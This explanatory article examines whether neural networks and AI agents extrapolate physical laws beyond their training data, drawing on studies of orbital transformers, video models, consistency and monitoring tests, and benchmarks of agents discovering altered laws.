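A network that sees 100 positions can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve, as Kepler would. With two positions it has much less of a curve to fit. Newton's laws provide a way to predict the next position from only two, if the time step Δt is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × Δt²

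The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line at constant speed, and the last term corrects for gravity. For example, suppose a planet follows a circular orbit of radius 1 around a star whose gravity produces an acceleration of 1 at that distance. If the planet moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0) in one time step of 0.2, continuing in a straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). Its true next position is (0.980, 0.199), so the correction is 0.04 towards the star, which is the acceleration times 0.2².

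Limiting the context to two positions is an inductive bias, but a much weaker one than building the law of gravity into the network. However, networks with longer contexts were more accurate when predicting further ahead, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to errors in any one of them. Training for accuracy alone would therefore favour the Keplerian network.

The evidence that the two-position network calculates forces is less direct than the R² of 0.999 suggests. Rearranging the formula gives the acceleration as (next − 2 × current + previous)/Δt², so any network that retains the last two positions and accurately predicts the next one contains the horizontal and vertical parts of the acceleration as weighted sums, even if it never calculates a force as a separate step. This doesn't explain why the strength of the force was also readable, because the strength is not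 a weighted sum of positions. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) makes the broader point that R² can be high even when the quantity accounts for little of the variation in a network's internal values, so a high R² does not show that the network organises its representation around that quantity.

Giving the original network a context of two positions would not directly repair it either. Liu and colleagues used the same star in every orbit, while the stars in Vafa and colleagues' simulations had masses from 0.5 to 5 times the sun's. Two positions are not enough to determine how strongly an unknown star pulls. The short-step formula also fails with six-month steps, because a planet at the inner edge of the simulated range goes round a star like the sun about three times in that period. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network with Newton's mechanism would perform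 much better in situations unlike its training data, but they did not test this.

### Building in the laws of motion

An earlier study, *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues, 2022), recovered the law of gravitation from real observations after its researchers had built other parts of Newton's theory into the network. They used NASA data on the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all. They trained the network on 30 years of positions at half-hour intervals and held back three more years for validation.

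Their graph network represents each body as a point and each pair as a connection. For each pair, a small neural network calculates a force from the two bodies' separation and adjustable "mass" values. The force on one body is the exact opposite of the force on the other, as Newton's third law requires. The model then adds the forces on each body and divides by its mass value to get the acceleration, following the second law. The researchers also rotated the solar system at random during training so the network would not learn a preferred direction.

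This left the network to learn the masses and how the force depends on mass and distance. Lemos and colleagues trained it directly on accelerations, which are closely tied to force, whereas the orbital transformer was trained only on positions and had to learn forces afterwards.

Symbolic regression on the trained force function tested over a hundred million formulas, and the one with the best balance of accuracy and simplicity had the form of Newton's law. When the researchers replaced the force function with this formula and estimated the masses again, the average error in the masses fell from 9.1% to 1.6%. The largest errors were for bodies whose masses have little effect on any observed motion, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. The orbital transformer faced the same difficulty with its planets.

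The formula also predicted the orbits better than the network it came from. The network's orbits began to drift after several months, while the formula with the new masses was as accurate over the three validation years as Newton's law with the correct masses. Lemos and colleagues expect the formula to apply at any scale, unlike the network, which is accurate only for inputs like those in training. The observations alone can't justify this, just as measurements between 0 and 1 could not determine how the parabola continued. The expectation comes from the built-in laws and the preference for short formulas, both of which happen to suit gravity very well. They stress that no method can discover a theory without some assumptions, and present their method as a tool for scientists who can supply those assumptions.

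### Video models and moving balls

Video generators learn from pixels, so they offer a test with fewer built-in assumptions. In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (2024), Kang, Yue and colleagues trained diffusion models on videos of simulated balls that rolled at constant speed, collided or fell. Diffusion models turn random noise into video step by step. Each model saw the first three frames of a video, enough to work out the speed, and generated the rest.

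For balls moving at constant speed, a model with 310 million parameters, trained on 3 million videos, had an average speed error of 0.012 when size and speed were within the training range, close to the measurement error of 0.010. Outside that range, its error was 0.427. More data didn't reliably help. A medium-sized model's error outside the range was 0.433 after training on 30,000 videos, 0.328 after 300,000 and 0.358 after 3 million.

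When the training data left a wide gap between slow and fast speeds, the model predicted that balls of medium speed would drift towards the speeds it had trained on. As the gap narrowed, it predicted medium speeds correctly. For collisions, it predicted well when the new pair of speeds was surrounded by pairs from training, but made large errors when the new pair was outside their range.

Kang and colleagues conclude that the models imitate the closest training example instead of applying a general law. In one experiment, they trained a model on fast balls moving in both directions. When given a slow ball moving right, the model sometimes predicted that it would turn round and move left. A fast ball moving right would have been closer in velocity, so what counts as "closest" depends on how the model compares videos. Another model, trained on red balls and blue squares, turned a blue ball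 into a blue square. In further comparisons, colour had the most influence on which examples the models imitated, followed by size, speed and shape.

The models did better at combining familiar objects in new ways. Kang and colleagues used eight types of object in groups of four and tested combinations absent from training. Human judges found 67% of the generated videos physically abnormal when training included six combinations, and 10% when it included 60. Handling new combinations is a different problem from handling unfamiliar speeds.

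Later researchers have looked for physical knowledge inside much larger video models. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran three such models backwards, from finished videos to noise, and recorded their internal activity. Linear probes on the best model's activity distinguished possible from impossible events with about 81% accuracy, while probes on the compressed video the models receive as input scored 50%, the same as chance. For Kang and colleagues' falling balls, probes recovered the starting position almost perfectly and the starting speed with an R² of at least 0.88.

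Kneifl, Skalski and colleagues (2026) found in *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* that probes could read speed, momentum and the strength of gravity from three models with 5 to 14 billion parameters. Some probes still worked when the researchers changed the background, the viewpoint or the shape of the object. A linear probe could barely read the strength of gravity from the input, even when the input contained no noise, so the models had done part of the extraction.

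These findings fit the idea that a model can contain physical information and still generate the wrong motion. Kneifl and colleagues summarise several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 in which generated videos looked plausible but broke physical laws. *World Models* (2026), a survey, concludes that current video models capture regularities that correlate with physics without enforcing its laws. But in both probing studies, the models processed existing videos and did not have to work out the motion. Measuring gravity in a video that already shows a ball falling correctly is easier than generating the fall, and a model could do the first without having a law that covers unfamiliar speeds.

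A model does not necessarily use the information that can be read from it. When Esmati and colleagues disrupted one layer at a time, the layers that most affected the generated video's plausibility were mostly not the ones where plausibility was easiest to read. Kneifl and colleagues found more direct evidence that a model uses one quantity, which way a ball is rolling. Their probe read this from a direction in the model's internal space. When they added that direction back into the model's activity, the generated ball rolled the other way.

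## How can the failure be detected?

Vafa and colleagues could tell that the orbital network had the wrong forces because they knew the right ones. Usually nobody has the right answers for the uncovered region. If two models give identical answers on every covered case, any statistic calculated from those answers, including accuracy, is the same for both and can't show which model is right elsewhere. To find out, a tester needs new data from the uncovered region, access to how the model learns or computes, or an assumption that links the region to the covered cases.

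Ordinary training easily produces models that fit the examples and miss the rule elsewhere. *From inverse problems to neural operators* (2026) reports an experiment in which small networks that started from different random weights fitted a noise-free curve equally well in the training region but made different predictions beyond it. This happened with all three sizes of training region. The paper adds that even a unique best fit may not be the process that generated the data. For example, exactly one straight line best fits a section of a parabola, but the data came from a parabola, not a line.

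### Holding out a region

Developers usually test a model on cases set aside at random. These cases come from the same source as the training data, so the score estimates the error for that source only. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that developers also use this score to refine the network's design and training settings by trial and error. Those choices therefore don't account for the model's error in other regions either.

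A better test of extrapolation is to set aside a whole region. Suppose again that the true rule is y = x², that the learner considers only straight lines, and that measurements are available from x = 0 to x = 1. The typical (root-mean-square) error depends heavily on which measurements the tester holds out:

| Training region | Held-out measurements | Error on training region | Error on held-out measurements |
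|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | Random points from 0 to 0.5 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.019 | 0.289 |
| 0 to 0.25 and 0.75 to 1 | 0.25 to 0.75 | 0.054 | 0.126 |

The random hold-out does not show the problem, but holding out the upper half gives an error about 15 times as large. Holding out the middle increases the error much less, because there are training points on both sides of the gap. If people will use the model beyond the range of its data, the held-out region should therefore be at the edge of that range.

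This method needs data from the held-out region, so it misses any failure that begins beyond the data. A curve that follows x² up to x = 1 and then continues as a straight line passes the test however the measurements between 0 and 1 are split. Splitting the data would not have helped with the bracket-reading networks of Li, Kaufmann and colleagues either, since both rules fit every training string.

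### Testing where the surviving rules disagree

A tester who can obtain new answers learns most from cases where the rules that still fit the examples disagree. The examples 16, 8, 2 and 64 fit both "powers of two" and "powers of two except 32". One answer about 32 decides between these rules, while no number of answers about 4 or 10 would, because both rules include 4 and exclude 10.

A learner can search for such cases by calculating the expected information gain, as the researchers did for Zendo scenes. But this calculation uses the learner's own probabilities. Consider the learner that allows only these two rules and "even numbers", with equal priors on "powers of two" and "even numbers":

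| Prior of "powers of two except 32", relative to "powers of two" | Expected information from asking about 32 | Expected information from asking about 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.91 bits | 0.001 bits |
| One thousandth | 0.02 bits | 0.003 bits |
| Zero | 0 bits | 0.003 bits |

With a small prior on the exception, 32 is still the better number to ask about, but a learner that asks only when it expects to learn enough might not ask. With a prior of zero, the learner prefers to ask about 10, which can only confirm the rule it already favors or make "even numbers" plausible again. Queries chosen to discriminate between the listed rules are therefore very efficient when the true rule is on the list, but they can miss an error that all the listed rules share. Using some queries to test random cases gives partial protection, as the Zendo results suggest.

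### Ensembles can agree and be wrong

A neural network has no explicit list of rival rules. Researchers can instead train several networks, called an ensemble, and look for inputs on which their predictions differ. This needs inputs from the uncovered region but not the right answers. For predictions fᵢ with average f̄, and any true value y,

average of (fᵢ − y)² = (f̄ − y)² + average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

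The last term measures the disagreement and doesn't involve y. The networks' average squared error is therefore at least as large as their disagreement. If two models predict 5 and 9 for the same input, their disagreement is 4, so their average squared error is at least 4 whatever the true value is.

Agreement among learners does not guarantee that their predictions are accurate. Ten learners that each fit a straight line to their own large sample of the parabola y = x² between x = 0 and x = 1 all predict about 2.83 at x = 3, where the true value is 9. Their disagreement is close to zero, but their squared error is about 38.

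Networks can agree on a wrong answer because they share training data and an inductive bias. Suppose training produces the wrong rule in 80% of runs. Five independent runs will then all learn the wrong rule about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). If training always produces the wrong rule, a larger ensemble doesn't help. An ensemble of bracket networks is more likely to contain both rules if the networks differ in their layers and training settings, rather than only in their random starting points.

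### Examining how a model learns or computes

Access to the model itself allows other tests, such as the inductive bias probe. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues looked at attention patterns, which show how strongly a transformer draws on each part of its input. Patterns on familiar strings predicted which rule a network would apply to new ones.

The researchers also disabled parts of the networks and found that some patterns that predicted the use of a rule in fact suppressed that rule. A pattern could therefore be a useful statistical sign without causing the behaviour. But to establish such a sign, researchers have to compare many networks and check their answers in the new region, which is rarely possible for a single large model.

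*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) proposes a method for predicting whether a single model will answer an unfamiliar input correctly. Researchers first identify the internal mechanism behind the model's correct answers on familiar inputs. They then check whether the model still uses that mechanism on the unfamiliar input, and predict a correct answer if it does. The paper tests the method on five tasks with several kinds of changed input.

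The method should catch a model that switches to a different procedure on new inputs, like the bracket networks that judged new strings by their first symbol. It could miss a model that keeps using the same mechanism where that mechanism no longer gives the right answer. For example, a network that counts brackets processes `)(` the same way as familiar strings and accepts it, which is wrong if the intended rule is nesting. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) describes detecting generalisation failures as a significant challenge for interpretability methods.

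### Is the model Bayesian at all?

Another approach checks whether a model's forecasts are consistent with one another, which requires no right answers. Suppose that a Bayesian learner considers every bias of a coin equally likely and has seen 7 heads in 10 tosses. Its forecast for heads is 8/12, or 2/3. Now let it invent the next toss from its own forecast and update on the result. After an invented head the forecast is 9/13, and after an invented tail it is 8/13. The average is

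2/3 × 9/13 + 1/3 × 8/13 = 2/3

The average forecast is unchanged, as it should be, because the invented toss contains no new information about the coin. Statisticians call this the martingale property. It must hold for any Bayesian learner that treats the observations as exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter.

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tests this property in models including Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. It gives the example of a company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to simulate the rest. If the property fails, the predicted result can depend on which patient the model simulates first.

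In one experiment, models continued a sequence of 50 coin tosses. Over 25 more tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian learner, although GPT-4 often did not. Over 100 more tosses, models fell outside this range more often. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly fell outside the expected range even on short continuations. The choice of prior can't easily explain these results, because after this many observations all reasonable priors give nearly the same test statistics.

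Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian. They focused on short continuations because small errors accumulate. A model with a 1% chance of error at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 100 steps.

Later work disputes how much the violations matter. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, since changing the order of the examples changes their forecasts. They ask instead how much predictive accuracy this costs. After 256 random symbols, the forecasts of the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 were 0.020 bits worse than the Bayesian ones with two possible symbols and 0.039 bits worse with four. The 14-billion-parameter version lost about half as much. (For this comparison, the researchers mixed 1% of a uniform forecast into the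 models' predictions.)

This is a good answer to the claim that the models are far from Bayesian, but it doesn't help much in detecting failures to extrapolate, because the measure, like the training loss, averages over typical sequences and hardly reflects rare ones.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, had Llama 3.1 8B answer the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, with its earlier answers in the prompt. The model's probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Putting five independently generated answers in the prompt beforehand greatly reduced the drift. The researchers note that stable average probabilities are necessary for the martingale property but don't prove it.

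A model can also fail such tests while making good decisions. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) studied transformers that learn from past rewards which of several options gives the highest reward. The standard Bayesian method for this problem, Thompson sampling, draws one possible state of the world from the posterior and picks the best option for it. Some of the transformers performed almost as well as Thompson sampling but gave different answers to histories that should have led to the same posterior. Those able to simulate future rewards also violated the martingale property. Designs that ignored the order of the history still failed such tests.

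A martingale test needs only the model's own continuations, and it can detect incoherent updating but not a bad prior or a missing rule. This is its main weakness for extrapolation, because coherent forecasts can still be wrong. A forecaster that gives every coin a 50% chance of heads, whatever it has seen, satisfies the martingale property. So does the exact Bayesian learner that fits a straight line to a parabola.

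A similar test applies to the confidence that a language model states in words. The *Martingale Score* (2025) compares the belief a model first expresses with the one it expresses after reasoning or reading new evidence. The score is the slope of a line that uses the first belief to predict the change in belief. A coherent learner's changes should not be predictable in this way, so its score should be zero. Suppose a model moves on average from 80% to 90%, and from 20% to 10%. The slope is 0.2/0.6, or about 0.33, which indicates that the model tends to reinforce what it already believed. But a model that is confidently wrong from start to finish also has a score of zero, so the score can't replace a check against correct answers.

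### Recovering the model's implied beliefs

Learners with different beliefs can make the same forecast for the next observation. Suppose one learner is certain that a coin is fair, while another thinks it lands either always heads or always tails, with equal probability. Both give heads a 50% probability on the next toss. Having them generate a longer sequence of tosses reveals the difference, because the first learner will produce a mixture of heads and tails, while the second will produce all heads or all tails.

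*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (Aswadi, Ma and Wei, 2026) uses this idea to estimate a transformer's implied prior and posterior. Its method, predictive Monte Carlo, samples many long continuations of a prompt from the network and fits a rule to each completed sequence. For a coin, the fitted rule is the share of heads. The distribution of the fitted rules approximates the posterior after that prompt, or the prior if the prompt is empty. For a small transformer trained on coins of every bias, the estimates closely matched the exact prior and the exact posterior after 5 ones and 27 zeros.

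The researchers then trained transformers on fixed lists of tasks, as Raventós and colleagues had done. With eight linear regression tasks, the recovered prior concentrated on those eight. Recovering the prior can therefore show that a network's prior is narrow before anyone tests the network on a new task. As the number of tasks grew, the posterior moved from the memorising learner's towards the generalising learner's, and the forgetting described earlier also appeared.

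Results for unfamiliar tasks are harder to interpret. When a prompt came from a regression task outside the list of eight, the recovered posterior matched neither the memorising learner's nor the generalising learner's. Aswadi and colleagues do not know whether the network's actual posterior differed from both or the method was not valid for the network. The method assumes that the order of observations stops mattering far enough into a continuation, which is guaranteed for an exact Bayesian learner on these tasks but not for a trained network. Attempts to check a related condition in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data, have been inconclusive because a conclusive check would require an enormous number of continuations.

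Predictive Monte Carlo also depends on the tester's choice of rule and inputs. In the regression experiments, the researchers fitted a weight vector to every continuation by least squares, which returns a vector even if the network's outputs follow no linear rule. They drew the inputs from the training distribution, so the results give little information about unfamiliar inputs. Whether the method works for large language models is unknown.

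### Testing a whole family of rules

If correct answers arrive over time, a tester can check whether any rule in the learner's family still fits. Li, Chen and colleagues do this in the Structural Revision Environment, with thresholds as the family. They compare the best threshold with a catch-all predictor, which assumes no rule and keeps a separate count of labels at each position. If it has seen a position n times, and the label was y in k of them, it gives y a probability of (k + ½)/(n + 1) the next time. The evidence against the family is

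E = log(probability that the catch-all predictor gave the observed labels) − log(their probability under the best threshold)

To see why this limits false alarms, suppose a particular threshold h is the true rule. Dividing the catch-all predictor's probability for each observed label by h's probability, and multiplying the results together, gives a ratio that starts at 1. On average, its next value equals its current one, because multiplying each possible label's factor by h's probability for that label leaves the catch-all's probability, and those probabilities add up to 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 1/α is therefore at most α. For example, the ratio can't have a 2% chance of reaching 100, because stopping at that moment would give an average final value of at least 2, and the average can't exceed 1.

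The best threshold fits at least as well as h, so the evidence E cannot exceed the logarithm of this ratio. A tester who raises the alarm when E reaches log 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever raising it falsely. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this one lets the tester check E after every observation and stop at any time. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) describes the same guarantee for monitoring a classifier after its release.

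The guarantee makes the test conservative. Suppose that positions 1 to 14 have each appeared once with the label that a threshold at 4 predicts, and that position 15 has appeared twice with the wrong label. The catch-all predictor has to learn about each position separately, so it gives these labels only about 0.01 times the probability that the best threshold gives them. It takes four more wrong labels at position 15 to raise this ratio above 100. A Bayesian learner needs far fewer if its hypothesis space includes the right alternatives, such as intervals and exceptions. *Anytime-valid goodness-of-fit test by e-spacings* (2026) notes that tests that compare the data with the best-fitting rule can be less powerful than tests designed to accumulate evidence as fast as possible.

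There is also a limit on how fast any test of this type can be. If D is the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true source and any rule in the family, the average number of observations before detection is at least

log(1/α) / D

Shekhar (2025) proves in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls* that, for observations with finitely many possible values, a test that uses a catch-all predictor approaches this limit as α becomes very small. For a reversed label at position 15, the limit depends on how often that position occurs. With α = 1%, the limit is 36 observations if the position makes up one sixteenth of the data and about 2,200 if it makes up one thousandth. If the position never occurs, D is zero and the evidence never builds up.

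The test detects a family that fails on the data it receives, even when the true rule is unknown, but it misses failures on inputs that never appear. An alarm also doesn't show what should replace the family, since an interval, an exception or a moved threshold could each have triggered it. Identifying the replacement requires more specific evidence, such as a jump in the predictions at the edge of the interval.

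An alarm also doesn't show whether a richer family is worth the penalty for using it. When Li, Chen and colleagues used the test to decide when to switch to the full predictor, a single alarm level lost 1.19 nats per sequence compared with their reference policy. Adjusting the level for each combination of penalty and sequence length reduced the loss to 0.42 nats, while small transformers trained to make the decision lost less than 0.1.

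### Detecting unfamiliar data

Correct answers often arrive late or not at all, so many monitors only check whether the incoming data have changed. *Betting on Moments* (2026) develops a test that scores how unusual each new case is compared with earlier ones. If the cases are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to have any rank among the scores so far. The test in effect bets that the ranks are not equally likely, and raises a warning once its winnings are large enough. Ville's inequality again limits false alarms.

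However, the data can change without making the predictions wrong. If a learner has found the true parabola, a detector would still raise an alarm when inputs began to arrive from around x = 3, although the learner's predictions there are correct. Conversely, a detector that checks only the inputs would miss a new task that uses familiar inputs but follows a different rule. Such a detector is therefore more useful for deciding when to collect correct answers than as a substitute for them. Researchers who train networks on simulations use related detectors to find observations that the simulator does not reproduce.

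The false-alarm guarantee also depends on where the scores come from. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examines models that keep adapting during use and monitor themselves with their own scores. The guarantee assumes that the scores are exchangeable as long as nothing has changed. A model that updates its weights between cases can break that assumption even when the incoming data are the same as before.

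## How well do AI agents find scientific laws that hold beyond their experiments?

The orbital transformer could learn only from the orbits that Vafa and colleagues simulated for it. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools and act on the results, can run its own experiments. It can collect data where rival explanations predict different results, but its choices also determine which regions go untested.

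### Why the tests use invented laws

An agent that submits Newton's law of gravitation may have inferred it from experiments or remembered it from a textbook. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *SCIGAME*, distinguish the two by pairing real laws with altered versions. In one altered version, the period of a pendulum depends on the mass of its bob. Twenty of the laws are historical, and 24 come from papers that appeared between 30 April and 15 September 2026. The agent submits a formula, which succeeds if all its predictions for a hidden set of inputs fall within a fixed tolerance. These are the results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026:

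| Laws | Accurate predictions, no experiments | Accurate predictions, four supplied observations | Accurate predictions, own experiments | Exact formula, own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, original | 56.7% | 100% | 100% | 63.3% |
| Historical, altered | 0% | 20.0% | 95.0% | 1.7% |
| Recent, original | 23.6% | 90.3% | 100% | 19.4% |
| Recent, altered | 0% | 41.7% | 98.6% | 16.7% |

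Without running any experiments, GPT-6 Astra accurately predicted more than half of the historical laws and none of the altered ones. A test that used only textbook laws would therefore partly measure memory.

Letting the agent choose its own experiments, with no preset limit, made most of the altered laws predictable, but successful runs on altered recent laws mostly took between 9 and 64 experiments. With a limit of eight, supplied observations worked better than experiments the agent chose. Weaker models could do worse with their own experiments than with supplied data. GPT-5.6 Terra's success rate on altered recent laws fell from 31% with supplied data to 6% with its own experiments.

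NewtonBench (Zheng and colleagues, ICLR 2026) also alters known laws. For example, gravity might weaken with the distance to the power 1.5 instead of 2. Its 324 tasks cover 12 areas of physics. In each task, the agent chooses values for the inputs and receives the output of the hidden law. The agent knows in advance which variables matter (*LLM-AutoSciLab*, 2026). According to *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026), the best models solved about 30% of the complex tasks, and slight measurement noise halved their success. NewtonBench first appeared in October 2025, so these scores are a poor guide to current models.

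A third test uses 118 problems from current research in six disciplines, where the formulas are less familiar (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*). Each problem has two versions. In one, the agent receives real data and looks for a formula that predicts held-out measurements. In the other, the researchers add new terms to a published formula, and the agent investigates the altered formula through a simulator.

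Remembering a published formula evidently helps models recover the published part of a law but not its new terms. To test memory of the formulas, Huang and colleagues asked fourteen models to write down each one from the names of its variables alone. All fourteen could do so for 11 problems, and none could for 46. In the simulator, the models recovered the published part of the law in 92% of attempts on the 11 familiar problems and 61% on the 46 unfamiliar ones. They recovered the whole law, including the new terms, in only 12% to 13% of attempts, however familiar the formula was.

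### Fit, prediction and recovery

Researchers can score a formula on how well it fits the data an agent collected, how well it predicts results under new conditions, and whether it is the true law. One of Huang and colleagues' problems shows how much the first two scores can differ. It concerns how the proton's distribution of electric charge, relative to a standard formula, varies with Q², a measure of how hard electrons strike the proton. The agent receives 37 measurements with Q² between 0.007 and 1.83 and must predict others between 2.07 and 5.85.

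GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model, tried six kinds of formula on this problem. All of them fitted the measurements with a typical error of about 0.012, but they gave very different predictions at the far end of the test range. Here x stands for Q², and the other letters are constants that the agent fitted separately for each formula:

| Formula | Value at Q² = 1.83 | Value at Q² = 5.85 |
|---|---|---|
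| 1 / (1 + ax + bx² + cx³) | 0.840 | 0.088 |
| (1 + ax) / (1 + bx + cx² + dx³) | 0.847 | 0.325 |
| 1 − ax / (1 + bx + cx²) | 0.840 | 1.024 |
| exp(−ax − bx²) | 0.861 | 0.526 |
| (r + (1 − r) exp(−ax)) / (1 + bx + cx²) | 0.848 | 0.339 |

The agent submitted the last formula, whose error on the new measurements was about 13% larger than the best published formula's, the third-best result. Eight of the fourteen models submitted formulas with at least twice the published formula's error, although seven of those eight formulas met every scientific requirement the researchers had set.

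Agents can also predict accurately without finding the law. GPT-6 Astra predicted the altered recent laws accurately in 98.6% of runs but submitted the exact formula in only 16.7%. Zhao and colleagues observe that strong models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a relationship that makes physical sense.

However, the exact-match criterion is harsh. In an easier version of the test, the agent received both the original and the altered formula and had only to identify which one applied. GPT-6 Astra predicted the altered recent laws accurately in 96% of runs but met the exact-match criterion in only 44%, so the low recovery rate for recent laws partly reflects the scoring. For altered historical laws, the match rate was 85% with the formulas supplied and 1.7% without them, so the agent's failure to find those laws is much clearer.

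The predictions are also a weaker test of extrapolation than they may seem, because each simulator defines its law over a limited range of inputs and the agent can experiment anywhere in that range. A polynomial that is accurate throughout the range can still be badly wrong outside it. AI proofs in mathematics don't have this problem, because a checked proof covers every case of its theorem.

Huang and colleagues score a formula only by comparing its structure with that of the hidden law. By this standard, OpenAI's GPT-6 recovered the complete law in 42% of the simulated problems, more than any other model. Its recovery scores had almost no correlation (0.06) with its prediction scores on the real data for the same problems. The simulated and real versions have different underlying laws, which may partly explain the weak correlation.

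Accuracy was also a poor guide to whether a formula made scientific sense. When two models' formulas for the same real data differed in accuracy, the more accurate one met more of the scientific requirements in only 54% of cases, counting ties as half. In a problem about neutron capture in gold, Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max submitted the most accurate formula, but that formula had a peak that is not in the data.

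### Two runs in the same world

DiscoverPhysics, by Wiemann and colleagues, gives agents less help than NewtonBench does. It has 22 simulated worlds with unfamiliar physics, such as hidden particles, extra dimensions or forces that change with time. The agent does not know which of these features matter. In each of up to 16 rounds, it can place particles, set their velocities and choose when to measure them. At the end, it submits a written explanation and a program that predicts motion.

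An attempt passes if the program predicts the paths of new particles with an error below 10% of their variance and the explanation scores at least 0.9 out of 1. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, marks the explanations using a human-written guide. The marking is not always convincing. One agent found an inverse-square force that predicted the new paths almost perfectly, but its explanation got half marks, partly because it did not mention a "fractional" operator, which can produce exactly an inverse-square force in two dimensions.

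Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 22%. The best open-weight model, Qwen3.5, passed 4.5%.

Two runs of Claude Opus 4.7 that differed only in random seed show how an agent can arrive at a right or a wrong law. In both runs, a fixed particle acts on a moving one with a force proportional to cos(πt/2)/r, where r is the distance between them and t is time. The force is attractive at t = 0, zero at t = 1, and repulsive at full strength at t = 2.

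In the unsuccessful run, the agent first tried a range of positions and times. From the motion at short times, it guessed an attraction proportional to 1/r that stays constant over time. It then measured at very short times, when the force has hardly changed (it stays within 5% of its initial strength until t = 0.2). In the third round, the agent tried to fit the constants of its law, but the fitting tool returned an error. It measured at even shorter times in the fourth round and submitted the 1/r law in the fifth, with 11 rounds unused.

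The successful run also began with a range of positions and times, but the agent noticed that the velocities rose and fell. It measured over much longer times in the second round. In the third, it concluded that the force depended on time and requested a fit to check this. The fit was good, and the agent submitted the right law in the fourth round.

The 1/r law accurately described the region the first agent chose to study. More measurements at short times would have made the agent more confident in the wrong law, just as more points between 0 and 1 made the learner more confident in the line it had fitted to a parabola.

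Chance explains only some of the failures. If Claude Opus 4.7 had a 26% chance of passing each world on each attempt, it would pass about 78% of the worlds at least once in five attempts. It passed only 50%, so it consistently failed on some worlds.

### Where the failed runs went wrong

Wiemann and colleagues looked for the main cause of each failure by the two best models on the 11 public worlds. They counted a run as a failure here if its predictions missed the accuracy threshold:

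| Main cause | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Never considered the right kind of law | 6 | 9 |
| Calculation failed when particles came very close | 2 | 8 |
| Experiments did not separate the rival laws | 8 | 1 |
| Program did not match the agent's reasoning | 5 | 0 |
| Dismissed a real effect as noise | 4 | 0 |
| Ignored warnings from the fitting tool | 2 | 2 |
| Stopped too early, or kept going too long | 3 | 0 |

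Claude Opus 4.7 assigned the causes of the failures, including its own, so the exact counts may not be fully reliable. About 15 of the 50 failures were programming or calculation errors, which provide little evidence of how well the agent inferred the law.

Experiments in a single regime can miss the effect of a variable, just as they can miss a change over time. In one world, the pull on a moving particle does not depend on that particle's mass, so heavier particles accelerate less. One agent concluded that mass had no effect on acceleration because it had never varied the mass alone.

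In other runs, agents collected the crucial evidence but still kept a familiar kind of law. One world contains 20 visible particles and ten invisible ones. In one run there, Claude Opus 4.7 measured an acceleration 6.7 times what the visible particles could produce and attributed the excess to noise and chaotic motion. No agent proposed hidden particles in any run. Some instead increased the strength of the visible particles until their combined pull was right at large distances. A learner makes this sort of compromise when its hypothesis space doesn't include the true rule.

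Another world has three kinds of particle, one of which repels. All ten runs submitted a law with only one kind of particle. In two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 had worked out that the particles differed but discarded the finding as overfitting. In a GPT-5.5 run, four fits in a row stalled at nearly the same large error, but the agent did not respond by trying a different kind of law.

A smaller model shows the same pattern on other tests. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration*, examined failed runs of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on NewtonBench and a set of chemistry problems. In about a quarter of these runs, the agent recognised that the evidence conflicted with its hypothesis but kept the hypothesis. On NewtonBench, the agent's most common error was making a claim that its own data did not support.

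An agent can also find a better law and submit a worse one. Huang and colleagues describe a run in which GPT-5.5 studied a simulated record of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere from 1958 to 2026. The hidden law had an exponential trend. The agent fitted an exponential curve and a quadratic one, then submitted the quadratic:

CO₂ = 369.4 + 1.880x + 0.01375x², where x is the year minus 2000

This quadratic formula fits the data closely, but its lowest point is around 1932, so it gives higher values for earlier years. For 1850 it gives 397 parts per million, about the same as for 2013. A growing exponential would keep falling towards a constant level further back in time.

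Such mistakes now seem to reduce the leading models' scores only slightly. Huang and colleagues used a held-out part of the real data to score every formula that agents tried, then compared the best with the one submitted. On a scale where the best published formula scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1, GPT-5.4 mini lost an average of 0.14 by submitting a worse formula than its best. GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5 lost only 0.03 to 0.04. This comparison covers only predictive accuracy, and the agents could not see the held-out data when they chose which formula to submit.

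### Rejecting a theory without finding its replacement

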